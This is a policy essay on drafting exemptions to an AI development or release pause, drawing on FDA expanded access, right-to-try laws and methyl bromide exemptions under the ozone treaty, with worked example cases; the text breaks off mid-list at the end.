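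Records without a control group are most convincing when a disease is rare and doctors know how it goes if untreated, because a large improvement then stands out. Plasma was much harder to judge this way. About three-quarters of RECOVERY's patients survived with usual care alone, so a doctor who saw a patient recover after plasma learned almost nothing about whether the plasma had helped.

The ddI programme shows how raw totals can mislead. By March 1990, 290 of its 7,545 expanded access patients (3.8%) had died, compared with two of the roughly 700 in the trials (0.3%). This was probably because the expanded access patients were much sicker, but the totals could not show that. The reports were more useful for tracking pancreatitis, a known side effect, because doctors had to report adverse reactions every month. By March, Bristol-Myers knew of 44 cases and six deaths, and planned to warn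 every doctor taking part.

Ellen Cooper, an FDA official, suggested in 1990 that some centres could randomize expanded access patients to different doses or different experimental drugs (Pink Sheet's *Parallel Track*). Every patient would get a drug, and researchers would still have a fair comparison. The activist group ACT UP also wanted more data from these patients. Some people object to using a sick person's last resort for research. Austria, for example, doesn't allow doctors to collect data systematically when they give an unapproved drug to a named patient. Polak and colleagues reply that treating people without recording what happens deprives future patients of knowledge and current patients of the chance to contribute to it.

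### The outcomes clause in the Right to Try Act

The Right to Try Act made it harder for the FDA to learn from exempted use. The agency may not let a right-to-try patient's outcome delay a drug's approval or count against the drug unless the company asks it to consider the outcome, or a senior official finds the outcome critical to judging the drug's safety and justifies this to the company in writing. Companies also report serious harm only in a yearly summary. Under expanded access, the FDA must hear of an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within 7 days and of other serious, unexpected reactions within 15.

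Supporters of the Act had argued that companies refused patients partly because they feared a bad reaction would count against the drug. Applied Clinical Trials' *Patient Demands vs Product Development* describes the same dilemma, since wide use outside trials may produce bad results that make approval harder. The ddI deaths show that the fear had some basis. A company that gives its drug to the sickest patients will see more deaths, and newspapers may blame the drug. Bristol-Myers warned that other companies would be wary of early access if the programme delayed ddI's approval.

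But the clause lets a company submit its good outcomes and usually keep the bad ones from counting, which makes the overall record misleading. Comparing right-to-try patients with equally sick people who did not get the drug would be a better protection, because the company would not be blamed for deaths that the disease caused.

An AI developer might ask for a similar clause, so that failures by exempted users could not delay a model's general release. A drafter should refuse, because a failure such as an attacker getting into a model through a hospital's account is some of the best evidence available about what would happen after release. Users do need some protection, or they will hide their mistakes. US aviation has a workable system, in which a pilot who promptly reports a violation can usually avoid a penalty unless it was deliberate. An AI regulator could offer the same protection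 to exempted users who report on time.

### What an AI pause should produce

The drafter of an AI pause should say what the time is for, because a pause doesn't produce knowledge by itself. Anthropic's pause on general release is supposed to produce better misuse filters. A development pause might aim for reliable ways to remove dangerous behaviour from models, tests that show when a model is too dangerous to release, and institutions with the staff to enforce the results.

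Reviewing exemption requests uses evaluators who could otherwise develop the tests that could end the pause. Suppose a regulator has 40 evaluators who each work 46 weeks a year, and each request takes one person two weeks. A hundred requests would take 200 weeks, or about 11% of the staff's year. A thousand would take more time than the whole staff has, leaving nobody to develop the tests. Funders may make this worse by favoring exemption reviews, because a hospital waiting for access is a more urgent and visible cause than a better test. The regulator should reserve staff for the pause's main work and charge fees, mostly to developers, to pay for exemption reviews.

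Exemptions can also remove the most informative users from a test. A misuse filter is hardest to get right for people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, such as security researchers and virologists. Under restricted release, these people get a model with fewer safeguards, so the developer learns less about how often its filter would wrongly stop them. The developer can solve this by running the new filter on exempted users' requests and recording what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Reviewers could then check a sample of those decisions.

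Exempted use and testing are easier to combine for AI than for medicine, because a hospital can use an exempted model and take part in a test on the same day, while a patient usually has to choose between exempted access to a drug and joining its trial. Even so, the developer should start the tests before or at the same time as it admits exempted users, as the draft rules for AIDS drugs required. Otherwise exempted use gets the head start that Fauci complained about.

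### Conditions for exempted users

Users who get an exemption should have to give the public evidence in return, starting with a record of how their outcomes compare with another group's. If a regulator approves 40 hospitals to use a paused model on scans, it could pick 20 at random to start three months before the rest and compare the two groups' missed tumours and false alarms. All 40 would still get access, and the developer might need to stagger the start anyway. Officials could also apply Cooper's idea about doses and give some users a weaker version. If it did equally well, everyone could switch to it.

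Randomizing would be wrong in an emergency, when a hospital made to wait might be attacked next. Defenders repairing software could instead run a released model on the same code afterwards and count how many of the real flaws it also found. In either case, the regulator should fix the measures before the work starts so that users can't later pick the ones that make their results look best.

Deadlines for incident reports should match how fast the harm spreads. The FDA's 7 days would be too slow for stolen weights or a hijacked account, which an attacker could exploit within minutes. A user should have to report a suspected break-in within 24 hours, and other serious events, such as harm to a patient or a model acting outside its task, within a week. The regulator should pass urgent warnings to every other exempted user, as Bristol-Myers did with its doctors. Users with nothing to report should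 have to say so in writing, since otherwise officials can't tell whether a silent user is safe or careless.

Outside evaluators should be able to check those reports against the developer's logs, question staff and repeat some of the user's work. Each user's results, including disappointing ones, should become public within a fixed time, perhaps six months. Details that would help an attacker could be subject to the same delays as in published safety research.

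The penalty for not reporting should be automatic. If a report is 30 days late, access through the developer's servers would stop until the report arrives, unless someone's life depends on that access. Users who hold the weights are harder to cut off, so they should agree in advance to let inspectors remove the weights. Officials may need to withdraw an exemption if the model proves dangerous, but they should not withdraw it just because a user reports that the model performed badly, since users would then learn to report only success.

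### Small users and the cost of reporting

These conditions could shut out the users who most need an exemption. The plasma programme reached thousands of patients at hospitals with no recent experience of trials, partly because its requirements on hospitals were light. A rural clinic that had to run its own controlled comparison would not apply. Monitoring also costs money. Bristol-Myers had to hire extra staff and set up on-site audits for ddI, according to the National Academies Press, and Levi thought probably only a larger company would take on so big a programme.

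The clinic's results would mean little on their own anyway. Suppose a paused model reads 95% of scans correctly and a released one reads 90%. If a clinic tests each model on a separate set of 100 scans, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 percentage points, too large for the clinic to tell which model is better. If 20 clinics pool their results, the margin shrinks to less than 2 points. The regulator or the developer should therefore design one comparison for all the clinics and do the analysis, so that each clinic only has to enter a few results on a short form.

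Exempting small users from every report would go too far, because a clinic with no security staff may be the easiest place for an attacker to get in. A drafter could scale most duties to the risk, as in the table, but give every user the same deadline for reporting break-ins.

| | Clinic using the developer's servers | Large organisation with direct access | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
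| Outcomes | Short form, pooled with similar clinics | Own results against a comparison group | Own results, plus tests of any changed model |
| Suspected break-in | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours and stop work |
| Outside evaluators | Spot checks of the developer's logs | Yearly visit and access to logs | Evaluator on site |
| Publication | Pooled results | Own results within six months | Own results, with security details withheld |

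The clinic's column costs the developer more than it costs the clinic, and some developers might respond by refusing small customers. The regulator could prevent this by letting developers serve large, profitable customers only if they also serve a reasonable number of small ones. It would also have to keep patients' records from leaving the clinic with the logs, for example by having the developer remove names before any evaluator sees the logs.

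## Keeping exemptions from growing

An exemption that starts with strict conditions can still grow if officials approve more applicants or lawmakers loosen the terms. The treaty that protects the ozone layer allowed two exemptions for the same chemical, and one has almost disappeared while the other is still large.

### The exemption that shrank

Methyl bromide is a toxic gas that kills insects, weeds and other pests. Farmers inject it into soil before planting, and shippers use it on logs, fruit and other goods. It damages the ozone layer, so in 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, added it to the substances they control. Rich countries had to stop making and importing it by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, except for exempted uses.

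To get a "critical use" exemption, a country had to show that losing the gas would cause a significant market disruption and that users had no feasible alternative acceptable for health and the environment. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which the members adopted in 1997, also allowed new production only if users did everything feasible to use less, existing stocks were too small to meet the need, and rich countries had research programmes on substitutes.

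In the United States, growers applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which consulted the Department of Agriculture on which uses to put forward. The treaty's technical advisers reviewed the request, and the members agreed on a cap in tonnes. The EPA then gave producers and importers allowances that expired at the end of the year, according to its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015). If any gas was left over, the EPA subtracted it from the next year's total. Each round took up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, so growers had to apply long before they needed the gas.

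The table shows the American caps that the members agreed on, in tonnes, except that the 2014 figure is the amount companies made or imported. The figures for 2006 to 2012 are rounded because the EPA published them as percentages of the 1991 level of 25,528 tonnes.

| Year | Tonnes for US critical uses | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,200 | 32% |
| 2008 | 5,400 | 21% |
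| 2010 | 3,200 | 13% |
| 2012 | 1,000 | 4% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |

The exemption was generous at first, letting Americans use more than a third as much in the first year of the ban as in 1991. By 2016 only Californian strawberry growers and makers of dry-cured pork still qualified. The EPA had turned down growers of tomatoes, peppers, grapes and other crops, as well as golf course superintendents, after finding that each had a feasible alternative.

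Requests for exemptions also fell worldwide. TEAP (2024), the treaty's panel of technical advisers, counted more than 140 for 2005, totalling 18,700 tonnes. For 2025 there was one, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery in Canada, and the treaty's members approved it.

These figures probably overstate how quickly users gave up the gas. TEAP warned that a smaller request did not prove farmers had found a substitute, because they might be using stocks from before the ban. In 2014 American distributors sold 198 tonnes of this older gas, compared with 356 tonnes under the exemption. But the reported stocks were shrinking too, so they could account for only part of the fall in requests.

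### The exemption without a cap

Countries can also use methyl bromide to keep pests from crossing borders, and the treaty sets no limit on the amount. The EPA's *Methyl Bromide* page defines quarantine treatment as treatment to keep particular pests out of an area, and preshipment treatment as treatment within 21 days of export to meet an official requirement. Nobody has to apply for a share of a national total, so this works more like a scope limit than an exemption.

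In 2024 the world used about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for quarantine and shipping, while the members allowed 3.9 tonnes for critical uses, according to TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026). Quarantine and shipping use had fallen by about 20% over several years, so this exemption did not grow. But it now accounts for nearly all permitted use, apart from the gas that factories turn into other chemicals. Since 2019 the amount of methyl bromide in the air has fallen more slowly or stopped falling, and TEAP doubts that it will fall much further unless emissions from quarantine and shipping do.

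The open category also included uses that belonged in the capped one. Only the United States counts treating nursery soil as quarantine use. Other countries treated it as an ordinary use and phased it out. In 2009 American nurseries may have used up to 1,476 tonnes under this label, about a third of that year's cap on American critical uses. The amount seems to have fallen since, but TEAP has no accurate figures.

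The open category has a fair defence. An invasive beetle can permanently damage a country's forests, so quarantine officials need a treatment that kills nearly every pest, and a substitute that works in a strawberry field may not be good enough. World trade in farm goods has also grown, and NAPPO, the plant protection organisation for North America, cites preliminary data suggesting that gas use per unit of trade may have fallen.

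But New Zealand's record suggests that many users could have switched sooner. The country used 857 tonnes for quarantine and shipping in 2021 and 26 tonnes in 2024, after it tightened its limits on human exposure to the gas. Exporters turned to another fumigant. They also began capturing the gas to keep it out of the air, which made it more expensive to use and made it worthwhile to strip the bark from logs instead. Some of the fumigation moved to India, so part of the fall is not a real reduction.

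### How right-to-try laws widened

Few patients have used the federal Right to Try Act, but lawmakers have kept widening right-to-try laws. The first state laws, from 2014, covered terminally ill people, and the 2018 federal act covers people with life-threatening diseases. Both required a drug to have completed phase 1.

Several states then passed what some call "Right to Try 2.0", which adds treatments made for one person, such as a gene therapy designed for a single patient's mutation. The older laws could not cover these treatments because an ordinary phase 1 trial makes little sense for a drug that only one person will take.

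Montana has gone furthest. In 2023 it stopped requiring patients to have a particular kind of illness, as the law firm Duane Morris (2025) explains. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) then set up licensed clinics for experimental treatments. A treatment must still have completed phase 1, but it no longer has to be in a current trial if a qualified medical institution has documented its safety. The consent form now refers to a patient's "desired health outcomes" as well as to diseases, which could cover a healthy person who wants to live longer.

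The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that the Montana House voted the bill down, revived it and then passed it by one vote. In April 2026 the state's health department proposed 25 rules for the clinics, according to Norton and Chan's *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026).

In 2025 New Hampshire widened its law to include individualized treatments but narrowed it from life-threatening conditions to terminal illness, according to the summary in *HB701* (2025), from the state's legislature, the New Hampshire General Court. The narrowing may have changed little, because the act as amended defines "terminal illness" in the words that federal rules use for "life-threatening".

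But a year later, the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1735-FN* (2026), approved on 10 July, extended the act to "qualifying severe illness", meaning a chronic and debilitating one. The change can take effect on 1 January 2027 at the earliest, and only if a legislative committee approves a report on whether the state could lose funding.

Congress may follow. Rossmann (2026), in *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*, reports that in June 2026 Representative Andy Biggs introduced a bill on individualized treatments for people with life-threatening or "severely debilitating" diseases, and Senator Ron Johnson introduced a companion bill.

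### Why some exemptions grow

People who gain from an exemption know that they do, but most of the people it puts at risk are unaware of it. In New Hampshire, the beneficiaries had experienced campaigners on their side. Norman (2025) of the Goldwater Institute, which had designed the model for the early state laws, told legislators that the 2025 bill would also attract biotechnology companies. After the 2026 bill passed, Americans for Prosperity's *Right to Try, Right to Hope* called the earlier law for terminally ill patients "an important first step". Campaigners can use each version of an exemption to argue for a broader one.

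Sympathetic cases make these campaigns hard to oppose. In *We saved our daughter overseas*, Riley (2026) asked Congress to spare other families from having to travel to another continent for treatment. A legislator who votes no has to refuse a parent for the sake of patients who might be harmed by a bad drug but can't yet be identified.

Sellers can also profit when more people use an exemption. Montana's clinics have a reason to want more patients, and a developer with an exempted AI model would have the same reason to want more users.

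Most right-to-try laws have no end date, so supporters have to win only once. Sceptics who want to narrow a law later have to persuade a legislature to take something away.

Often nobody counts how many times an exemption is used. A New Hampshire bill would have made clinics and doctors report each right-to-try patient's illness, without names, so that the state could publish a yearly total. The New Hampshire General Court's *Senate Bill 616-FN* (2026) estimates the cost at between $202,000 and about $1 million in the first year, and up to $149,000 in the next. Two Senate committees backed the bill unanimously, but the Senate set it aside on 12 March and it did not become law.

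Without a count, supporters' claims are hard to check. President Trump says the federal Right to Try Act has saved thousands of lives. Kiely (2026) reports in *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* that researchers who have long studied access to experimental drugs consider this a great exaggeration.

Methyl bromide users were organised as well. American farmers had powerful allies, and in 1998 Congress delayed the American ban from 2001 to 2005. The critical use exemption still shrank, so an organised lobby does not make growth inevitable. Growers had to prove their case again every year, under a cap that other countries had to approve. Better substitutes also helped, though it is hard to separate their effect from that of the rules. The rules contributed to the substitutes by requiring applicants to have research plans for replacing the gas.

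### Limiting what sellers may charge

The rules for expanded access directly limit a company's profit. Under section 312.8 of the federal drug regulations, a company needs the FDA's written permission to charge for an unapproved drug. It may recover only its direct costs, such as materials and labour for the patients' doses and shipping. It may not charge for past research or for a factory it is building for later sales. If it supplies a group of patients, it can add the cost of monitoring them and reporting to the FDA, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation.

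The FDA's permission to charge for a drug under expanded access lasts for up to a year, and the company can ask to renew it. The company must give reasonable assurance that charging will not interfere with the drug's development. For wide treatment use, it must show that its trials have enough patients and that the drug is making progress towards approval. If charging does interfere, the FDA withdraws its permission. A company therefore can't sell a drug through expanded access and neglect its trials.

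The federal Right to Try Act also limits what companies can charge to their direct costs. The New Hampshire General Court's *Right to Try Act* limits manufacturers to charging the cost of making the drug, and patients don't qualify if the manufacturer is paying their doctor directly to provide it. Montana removed its limit in 2025. Its clinics can set any payment arrangement, including one in digital currency, but must put 2% of their net profits towards free treatment or health insurance for residents, which gives residents a small stake in the clinics' growth.

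A drafter could apply the FDA's rule to a pause on releasing AI models. If a developer spends $3 on computing to process a million tokens for an exempted user, and $1 to keep and check the logs, it could charge at most $4, even if the model would earn more on the open market. It could not charge for training the model, because it would have spent that money anyway.

A price limit would not remove every motive to widen an exemption. A developer that sells at cost still gains customers who build their work around its model and may pay full price when the pause ends. If the exemption is for training, the developer profits later by selling the new model. The exemption should therefore bar the developer from using or selling that model for anything but the exempt purpose until the pause ends. A price limit that is too low could lead developers to turn away small customers, so it should let them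 recover the cost of handling a clinic's reports.

### Forty small grants

Suppose a development pause stops all large training runs, and each applicant for an exemption asks to use 2% of the computing that the industry used for training before the pause. An official who considers one request alone could reasonably decide that 2% is harmless. But forty such approvals would restore 80% of the earlier computing, although nobody decided to allow that much.

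A drafter should therefore first set the total computing that exemptions may use. If the pause is meant to stop at least 90% of the computing done before it, exemptions together can use no more than 10%, which leaves room for five grants of 2%. Regulators then decide whether each applicant deserves one of the five places more than the others do, instead of whether its project would do much harm. The total must fall every year, as a training threshold must.

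When the pause is on release, the cap should limit the combined risk that someone steals or misuses a model, not the amount of computing. If each organisation has an independent chance *p* of letting an attacker in, officials can keep the chance of at least one break-in below a limit *T* by approving no more than ln(1 − *T*) / ln(1 − *p*) organisations. With *p* at 1% and *T* at 20%, they could approve 22. If better security cut *p* to 0.1%, they could approve 223. Officials would have only rough estimates of *p*, but this kind of cap would at least give applicants a reason to improve their security.

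The ozone rules suggest how finely to divide a cap. The EPA considered giving each farming sector its own share of methyl bromide but decided this would be too hard to run. It instead set one limit for treating soil and another for treating harvested goods. An AI regulator could likewise set separate caps for training, holding a model's weights and using a model on the developer's servers, without setting one for each sector, such as hospitals or banks.

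The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/7* also let a country use up to 20 tonnes in an emergency just by notifying the secretariat. The treaty's technical advisers then judged the use against the ordinary criteria, and the members reviewed it at their next meeting. An AI pause could reserve part of each cap for emergencies in the same way.

A cap will sometimes turn away deserving applicants because they applied late. The regulator could reduce the problem by ranking applications together twice a year instead of approving them as they arrive, and by letting strong new projects replace weak old ones. Some good projects will still be turned away, and adopting a cap means accepting that.

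Officials might also treat the cap as a budget they ought to spend. In 2005 American users needed only 7,170 of the 9,553 tonnes allowed. If they had been able to save the rest, they could have used it in later years, when the cap was lower. Unused computing allowances under an AI exemption should expire too.

### Expiry, proof and a public register

A sunset clause ends an exemption on a fixed date unless someone renews it. A commenter asked the EPA to announce an end date for all methyl bromide exemptions. The agency replied that neither the treaty nor American law set one for critical uses, although the treaty's members had meant that exemption to be temporary. The critical-use exemption nearly ended anyway, because its yearly allowances expired. A drafter therefore doesn't have to predict when hospitals will no longer need a paused model, as long as each hospital's permission expires.

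One year is a sensible term for most AI exemptions. If the regulator has not decided on renewal by the end date, the exemption should lapse, but the regulator could extend it once, for perhaps 60 days, when the delay is its own fault. Without that extension, a hospital that had done everything right could lose its exemption because an official was slow.

An expiry date achieves little if officials renew by habit, as health secretaries did with the COVID-19 public health emergency. It needs to come with a rule on who must prove what before a renewal. The EPA made applicants for methyl bromide exemptions show that they had no feasible alternative, were reducing their use and had plans to test substitutes. Members of the Montreal Protocol had also agreed that countries should avoid increasing their later requests except in unforeseen circumstances.

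A user renewing an AI exemption should have to show that:

- the best released model still cannot do the work, on a new sample that officials choose;
- it has filed every report and fixed any security problem;
- it is asking for no more computing or users than last time, or something it could not have foreseen has changed;
- it has a plan for moving to a released model.

The last condition needs adjusting for small users. A strawberry growers' association can pay for research into other fumigants, but a clinic can't build a replacement for a paused model. The developer is better placed to build one, such as a narrower version that only reads scans. The clinic's plan could be to switch once that version passes the test. Clinics with the same need could also renew their exemptions together.

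Renewals are easier to judge if everyone can see what has already been approved. A public register should list each exemption's industry, purpose, model version, permitted computing power or number of users, and start and end dates, along with every renewal, refusal and change. New Hampshire's cost estimate for counting its right-to-try patients suggests that a simple register would be cheap compared with the evaluators a pause would need anyway.

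The register should also cover what users still hold after their exemption ends. Only countries that apply for critical uses have to report their stocks of methyl bromide, and TEAP suspects that other countries may hold about 1,000 unreported tonnes. Former users of an AI exemption could likewise keep a copy of the weights or a model trained under an old grant, so they should stay on the register until an inspector confirms the deletion.

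### Signs that a pause is being hollowed out

A regulator can watch for exception creep only if it collects the right data from the first day. The table lists the main signs. The first three show that the pause is losing its effect, and the others are earlier warnings.

| Sign | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Exempted training uses a rising share of the computing used before the pause | Computing used under each exemption, and the total for a year before the pause |
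| Exempted models improve as fast as models did before the pause | The same tests, run on models from before the pause and on every new one |
| The combined risk of a break-in rises | Number of approved organisations, and results of security tests on each |
| Work moves into a category that has no cap | Every ruling that an activity is outside the pause, and what the user did before it |
| Amendments stretch words such as "medical" or "critical" | Each version of the rule, with the purposes officials approved under it |
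| Officials renew nearly everything for the same amount or more | Renewals requested, refused and reduced each year |
| Users rely on emergency permission for ordinary work | Number and length of emergency exemptions, and who gets them repeatedly |
| Developers profit from exempted users | Audited income and direct costs |
| Reports stop arriving | Reports due and received from each user |

The baseline has to come from a year that is already over. The members of the ozone treaty agreed in 1992 to measure methyl bromide against 1991 levels, so companies could not inflate the baseline by making more. If governments announced an AI pause that used the coming year as its baseline, developers would have a good reason to use as much computing as possible before the pause began.

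Some warning signs have innocent explanations. A high renewal rate may mean that weak users gave up before applying, just as the FDA's 99% approval rate leaves out patients whom companies refused. Officials are also bad judges of their own leniency. The rule should therefore set thresholds in advance, such as exempted computing reaching half its cap within six months. Once a threshold is reached, the regulator must stop approving new exemptions until an outside body has reviewed the existing ones.

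Work moving outside the pause is the hardest sign to measure, because those who move it no longer have to report. When American nurseries' methyl bromide left the capped category, for example, TEAP lost track of the amount. The regulator should publish every ruling that an activity is outside the pause, and the company that benefits should keep reporting its computing for at least a year afterwards.

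### When growth is justified

An exemption may need to change as regulators learn more. The people who drafted the first right-to-try laws could hardly have written rules for drugs designed around one patient's genes, and it would be perverse to exclude those patients because the drafters had not thought of them. The first AI exemptions will rest on guesses about which uses are dangerous. If two years of hospital use produce no break-ins and many earlier diagnoses, it would be reasonable to admit more hospitals. A regulator that treated every expansion as creep would ignore that evidence.

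The case for New Hampshire's latest change is partly of this kind. Van Etten argued in *Testimony in Support of HB 1735* that patients with ALS, Huntington's disease or severe Crohn's disease face irreversible decline but can't try something new until they are dying. ALS and Huntington's are fatal, so the act's broad definition of terminal illness probably covers them already. Severe Crohn's disease is a better example, because it can ruin a patient's life but is unlikely to be fatal.

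The New Hampshire legislature widened the law in the same session in which the Senate set aside a bill to count the patients treated under it. Montana passed its 2025 law before it had collected outcomes from the people who qualified under the 2023 one. Both states may turn out to be right about the patients they added, but neither based the decision on results from patients who were already eligible.

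To keep exemptions from growing without evidence, officials should widen one only after publishing results from its existing users, and the wider version should have its own end date. New users should fit within the existing cap if possible. If they can't, only the legislature or treaty members that created the pause, and not the officials who handle individual applications, should be able to raise the cap, by a public vote on the new total.

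## Three requests taken through the rules

Drafters can test an exemption clause by running requests through it before the pause begins. The clause below, the three applicants and their figures are invented. The examples assume a pause that stops both the training of more capable models and the general release of the newest existing model, which its developer is withholding.

### A model clause

1. *Eligibility.* The Regulator may grant an exemption only if the applicant shows that (a) without it, identifiable people are likely to die, suffer lasting harm or lose an essential service within a year, or the work is research on making AI safer and the applicant will publish its code and results, apart from any details that the Regulator lets it withhold; (b) no system that the pause permits does the work nearly as well; (c) the applicant is asking for the least capable system that is good enough;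 and (d) the exemption will not make other people noticeably less safe.
2. *Gatekeeper.* An exemption starts when the model's developer and the Regulator have both agreed to it in writing and the Regulator has published its reasons, except that a user whom the Regulator has already vetted may start on the developer's servers once the Cybersecurity Agency declares an emergency, and must stop after 72 hours if the Regulator has not agreed.
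3. *Conditions.* The user must do only the work that the exemption names, must not use the system or its answers to build a more capable one, must open its records to the Regulator's inspectors, must report a suspected break-in within 24 hours, and must publish its results within six months.
4. *Cap.* The Regulator must refuse any exemption that would take the total above the limits in the Schedule, which only the legislature may raise.
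5. *End date.* An exemption ends after one year, or after 30 days if it began in an emergency, unless the Regulator sets an earlier date or the user applies again and passes every test again.
6. *Revocation.* If the system proves dangerous or the user breaks a condition, the Regulator may suspend the exemption at once, unless stopping would endanger someone's life, and must then give its reasons within seven days and confirm that the user has deleted every copy of the system.

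The Schedule sets two limits. Exempted research may use at most 10% of the computing that all developers used for research in the last full year before the pause, and this share falls every year. The combined chance that an attacker gets in through any user of a withheld model may be at most 20% a year. If each user's risk is small and independent of the others, the individual risks can add up to about 22 percentage points (−ln 0.8 = 0.223). The Schedule reserves 4 of these for emergencies and leaves 18 for everyone else.

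The Regulator also publishes a pass mark for "nearly as well". A permitted system passes if it gets at least 90% of the correct results that the withheld one gets on the same test.

### Real clauses to check it against

Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA can ban a chemical and then exempt particular uses. The Act has a general exemption and a separate one for PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. The table compares both with the carve-outs in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

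| | General exemption, section 6(g) | PCB exemption, section 6(e) | Carve-outs in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Any one of three grounds: a critical use without a feasible safer alternative; serious disruption to the economy, national security or critical infrastructure; or a substantial benefit to health, safety or the environment | No unreasonable risk, and good-faith efforts to develop a substitute | Activities that the technical body's head deems safe |
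| Gatekeeper | EPA, by making a rule | EPA, by making a rule | Technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |
| Conditions | Records, monitoring and reports, where EPA finds them necessary | Any terms EPA sets | Supervision of runs above the ban line |
| Cap | None | None | None |
| End date | Any period EPA finds reasonable | One year at most | None |
| Revocation | EPA must make another rule | No separate procedure | Technical body can pause a monitored run |

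The hospital and the grid operator below could probably use section 6(g), the hospital on health grounds and the grid operator on grounds of critical infrastructure. The developer would have to argue that its research was critical or that national security depended on it. The model clause is stricter because an applicant has to pass every test, not just one. Its requirement to publish reasons comes from section 6(g), under which the EPA must publish its analysis of why an exemption is needed.

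The Act also shows how much an exemption's end date depends on the wording. PCB exemptions can last at most a year. Under the flexible wording of section 6(g), the exemptions for TCE, a degreasing solvent, end between December 2031 and December 2074, according to the eCFR's *§ 751.325 Exemptions*. The longest cover laboratory work and the clean-up of polluted groundwater, which can take decades, so the dates may be sensible for a solvent, but nobody can say today which AI model a hospital will need in 2074.

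Neither exemption in the Act has a cap. The TCE rules limit growth in one industry by letting makers of battery parts use the solvent only at plants that were already using it before 18 February 2025. This keeps newcomers out, but an AI version would favour whichever hospitals happened to apply first.

### A hospital network and 400 children a year

The network sees 400 children a year with serious undiagnosed illnesses. It wants to use the withheld model to suggest diagnoses, and asks for 900 doctors to have access.

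The Regulator first asks who a refusal would harm. The network can point to the children already waiting. Its records show that a diagnosis changes treatment for about one child in four, so the benefit is smaller than the number of diagnoses suggests.

Officials then pick 200 closed cases at random, remove the final diagnoses, and give the cases to both models. The best released model gets 62 right. The withheld model gets the same 62 and another 34. The released model therefore gets 65% as many right as the withheld one, well short of the 90% pass mark. Over a year, the withheld model should diagnose about 68 more children (34/200 × 400), though with a sample this size the true figure could be from about 50 to 90. Treatment would change for about 17 of the 68.

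Next, officials look for a smaller system. A weaker withheld model gets 71 right, which is also too few. But the network doesn't need 900 users, since its 12 rare-disease specialists see all these children. Those specialists also don't need a model that can write code or browse the internet. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, accept only a child's records, and return only a list of possible diagnoses.

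**The answer is yes, for one year, for the 12 specialists.** They must try the released model first and use the withheld one only for the children whose cases remain unsolved, about 276 of them. Parents must consent, and a specialist must confirm each suggestion with a laboratory test before treating a child. The developer may charge only its direct costs.

The Regulator estimates a 0.1% chance a year that an attacker gets in through this narrow connection. That uses 0.1 of the 18 ordinary points, so 180 similar networks could fit.

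The renewal file can be a few pages long. It should give the number of children whose records went to the withheld model, the confirmed diagnoses, the changes in treatment, the wrong suggestions, and any needless tests that followed from them. It should also report any break-ins, or state that there were none. A yearly file is not unusual in medicine. According to the FDA's *Expanded Access*, companies that supply unapproved drugs must file annual reports on programmes that last a year or longer. Officials add a new comparison of the withheld model with the best released one. If the network diagnosed 20 extra children instead of the expected 68, the Regulator should find out why before renewing.

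**A released model does nearly as well.** Now suppose another company releases a model that gets 92 of the withheld model's 96 correct diagnoses. That is 96%, so the network's request is refused. The network can use the new model without asking anyone, but it would miss about eight diagnoses a year that the withheld model would get right. The sample has only four misses, so the true number could be between 2 and 20. If all four missed cases involve one group of diseases, the network could apply again for those diseases alone.

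### A grid operator and 30 days

Attackers are exploiting a flaw in control software that a grid operator uses at 140 substations. The operator fears that the software has other flaws and wants the withheld model for 30 days, without its filters on hacking, to find and fix them.

The operator can't declare its own emergency, so the Cybersecurity Agency confirms that attacks are under way and that the substations run the affected software. Because the Regulator vetted the operator's security team before the pause, the team starts work on the developer's servers the same day.

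That leaves 72 hours to check the rest. Officials can't wait for the operator to discover new flaws, so they hide ten known ones in a copy of the software and give the released model and the withheld model a day each to find them. The released model finds three and the withheld one finds eight. Other people are at risk whether or not the request is granted, because a repair would protect everyone on the grid, but an attacker who took over the operator's account could use the model against anyone.

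**The answer is yes, for 30 days.** Twenty named engineers may use the model on a copy of the software with no connection to the live grid. An engineer must test every repair before installing it. The operator must tell the software's maker about each flaw, so that other grids can fix it too. The operator must also delete any attack code the model writes to prove a flaw is real.

The TCE rules contain a similar clause for emergencies at NASA. NASA must have no feasible safer alternative and must explain each use to the EPA within 15 working days. But NASA decides for itself whether there is an emergency, and can continue past 15 days if it documents a justification. Copying that deadline here would be a mistake, because the operator could use three weeks of its 30 days before the Regulator heard about it.

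Direct access without filters is riskier than the hospital's connection. If the chance of a break-in is 5% over a year and spread evenly, it is about 0.4% over 30 days. The exemption therefore uses about a tenth of the emergency reserve, which can cover nine such cases a year.

On day 30 the operator files a closing report. Suppose the model found 31 real flaws, the engineers repaired 27, and the other four repairs are waiting for spare parts. The report should list all 31, show how many of them the released model found when the engineers later ran it on the same code, and confirm that the developer has closed the accounts. The four remaining repairs would not justify another 30 days, since the engineers don't need the model to install parts.

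If the operator instead asks to keep access permanently, the answer becomes no, because the emergency has ended and no exemption can last more than a year. The operator can still reasonably argue that its software changes every few months and attackers don't go away. But permanent access would use 5 of the 18 ordinary points every year, so only three operators could have it. Over ten years, the chance of a break-in through this operator alone would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

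It could instead apply through the ordinary route for one 30-day inspection a year, which would lower the ten-year risk to about 4%. A scanning tool that returned only repairs, like the one Anthropic offers business customers, might be enough for the rest of the year.

### A developer and 10% of its former research computing

Before the pause, the developer used 30% of the industry's research computing. It asks for 10% of its own former research computing for "alignment work".

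The Regulator should first find out how much that is. In Larsen and Dean's example, a developer uses 64% of its computing for capability research and 4% for research that has little effect on capability. A developer with the same division would be asking for 6.8% of its total computing, a tenth of the two shares combined. That is 1.7 times what it previously used for the second kind of research. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the 64% includes projects that improve both safety and capability, and some of the developer's old safety work may be among them. But the Regulator should ask for a list of projects instead of accepting the label.

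The list divides the 10% into three parts:

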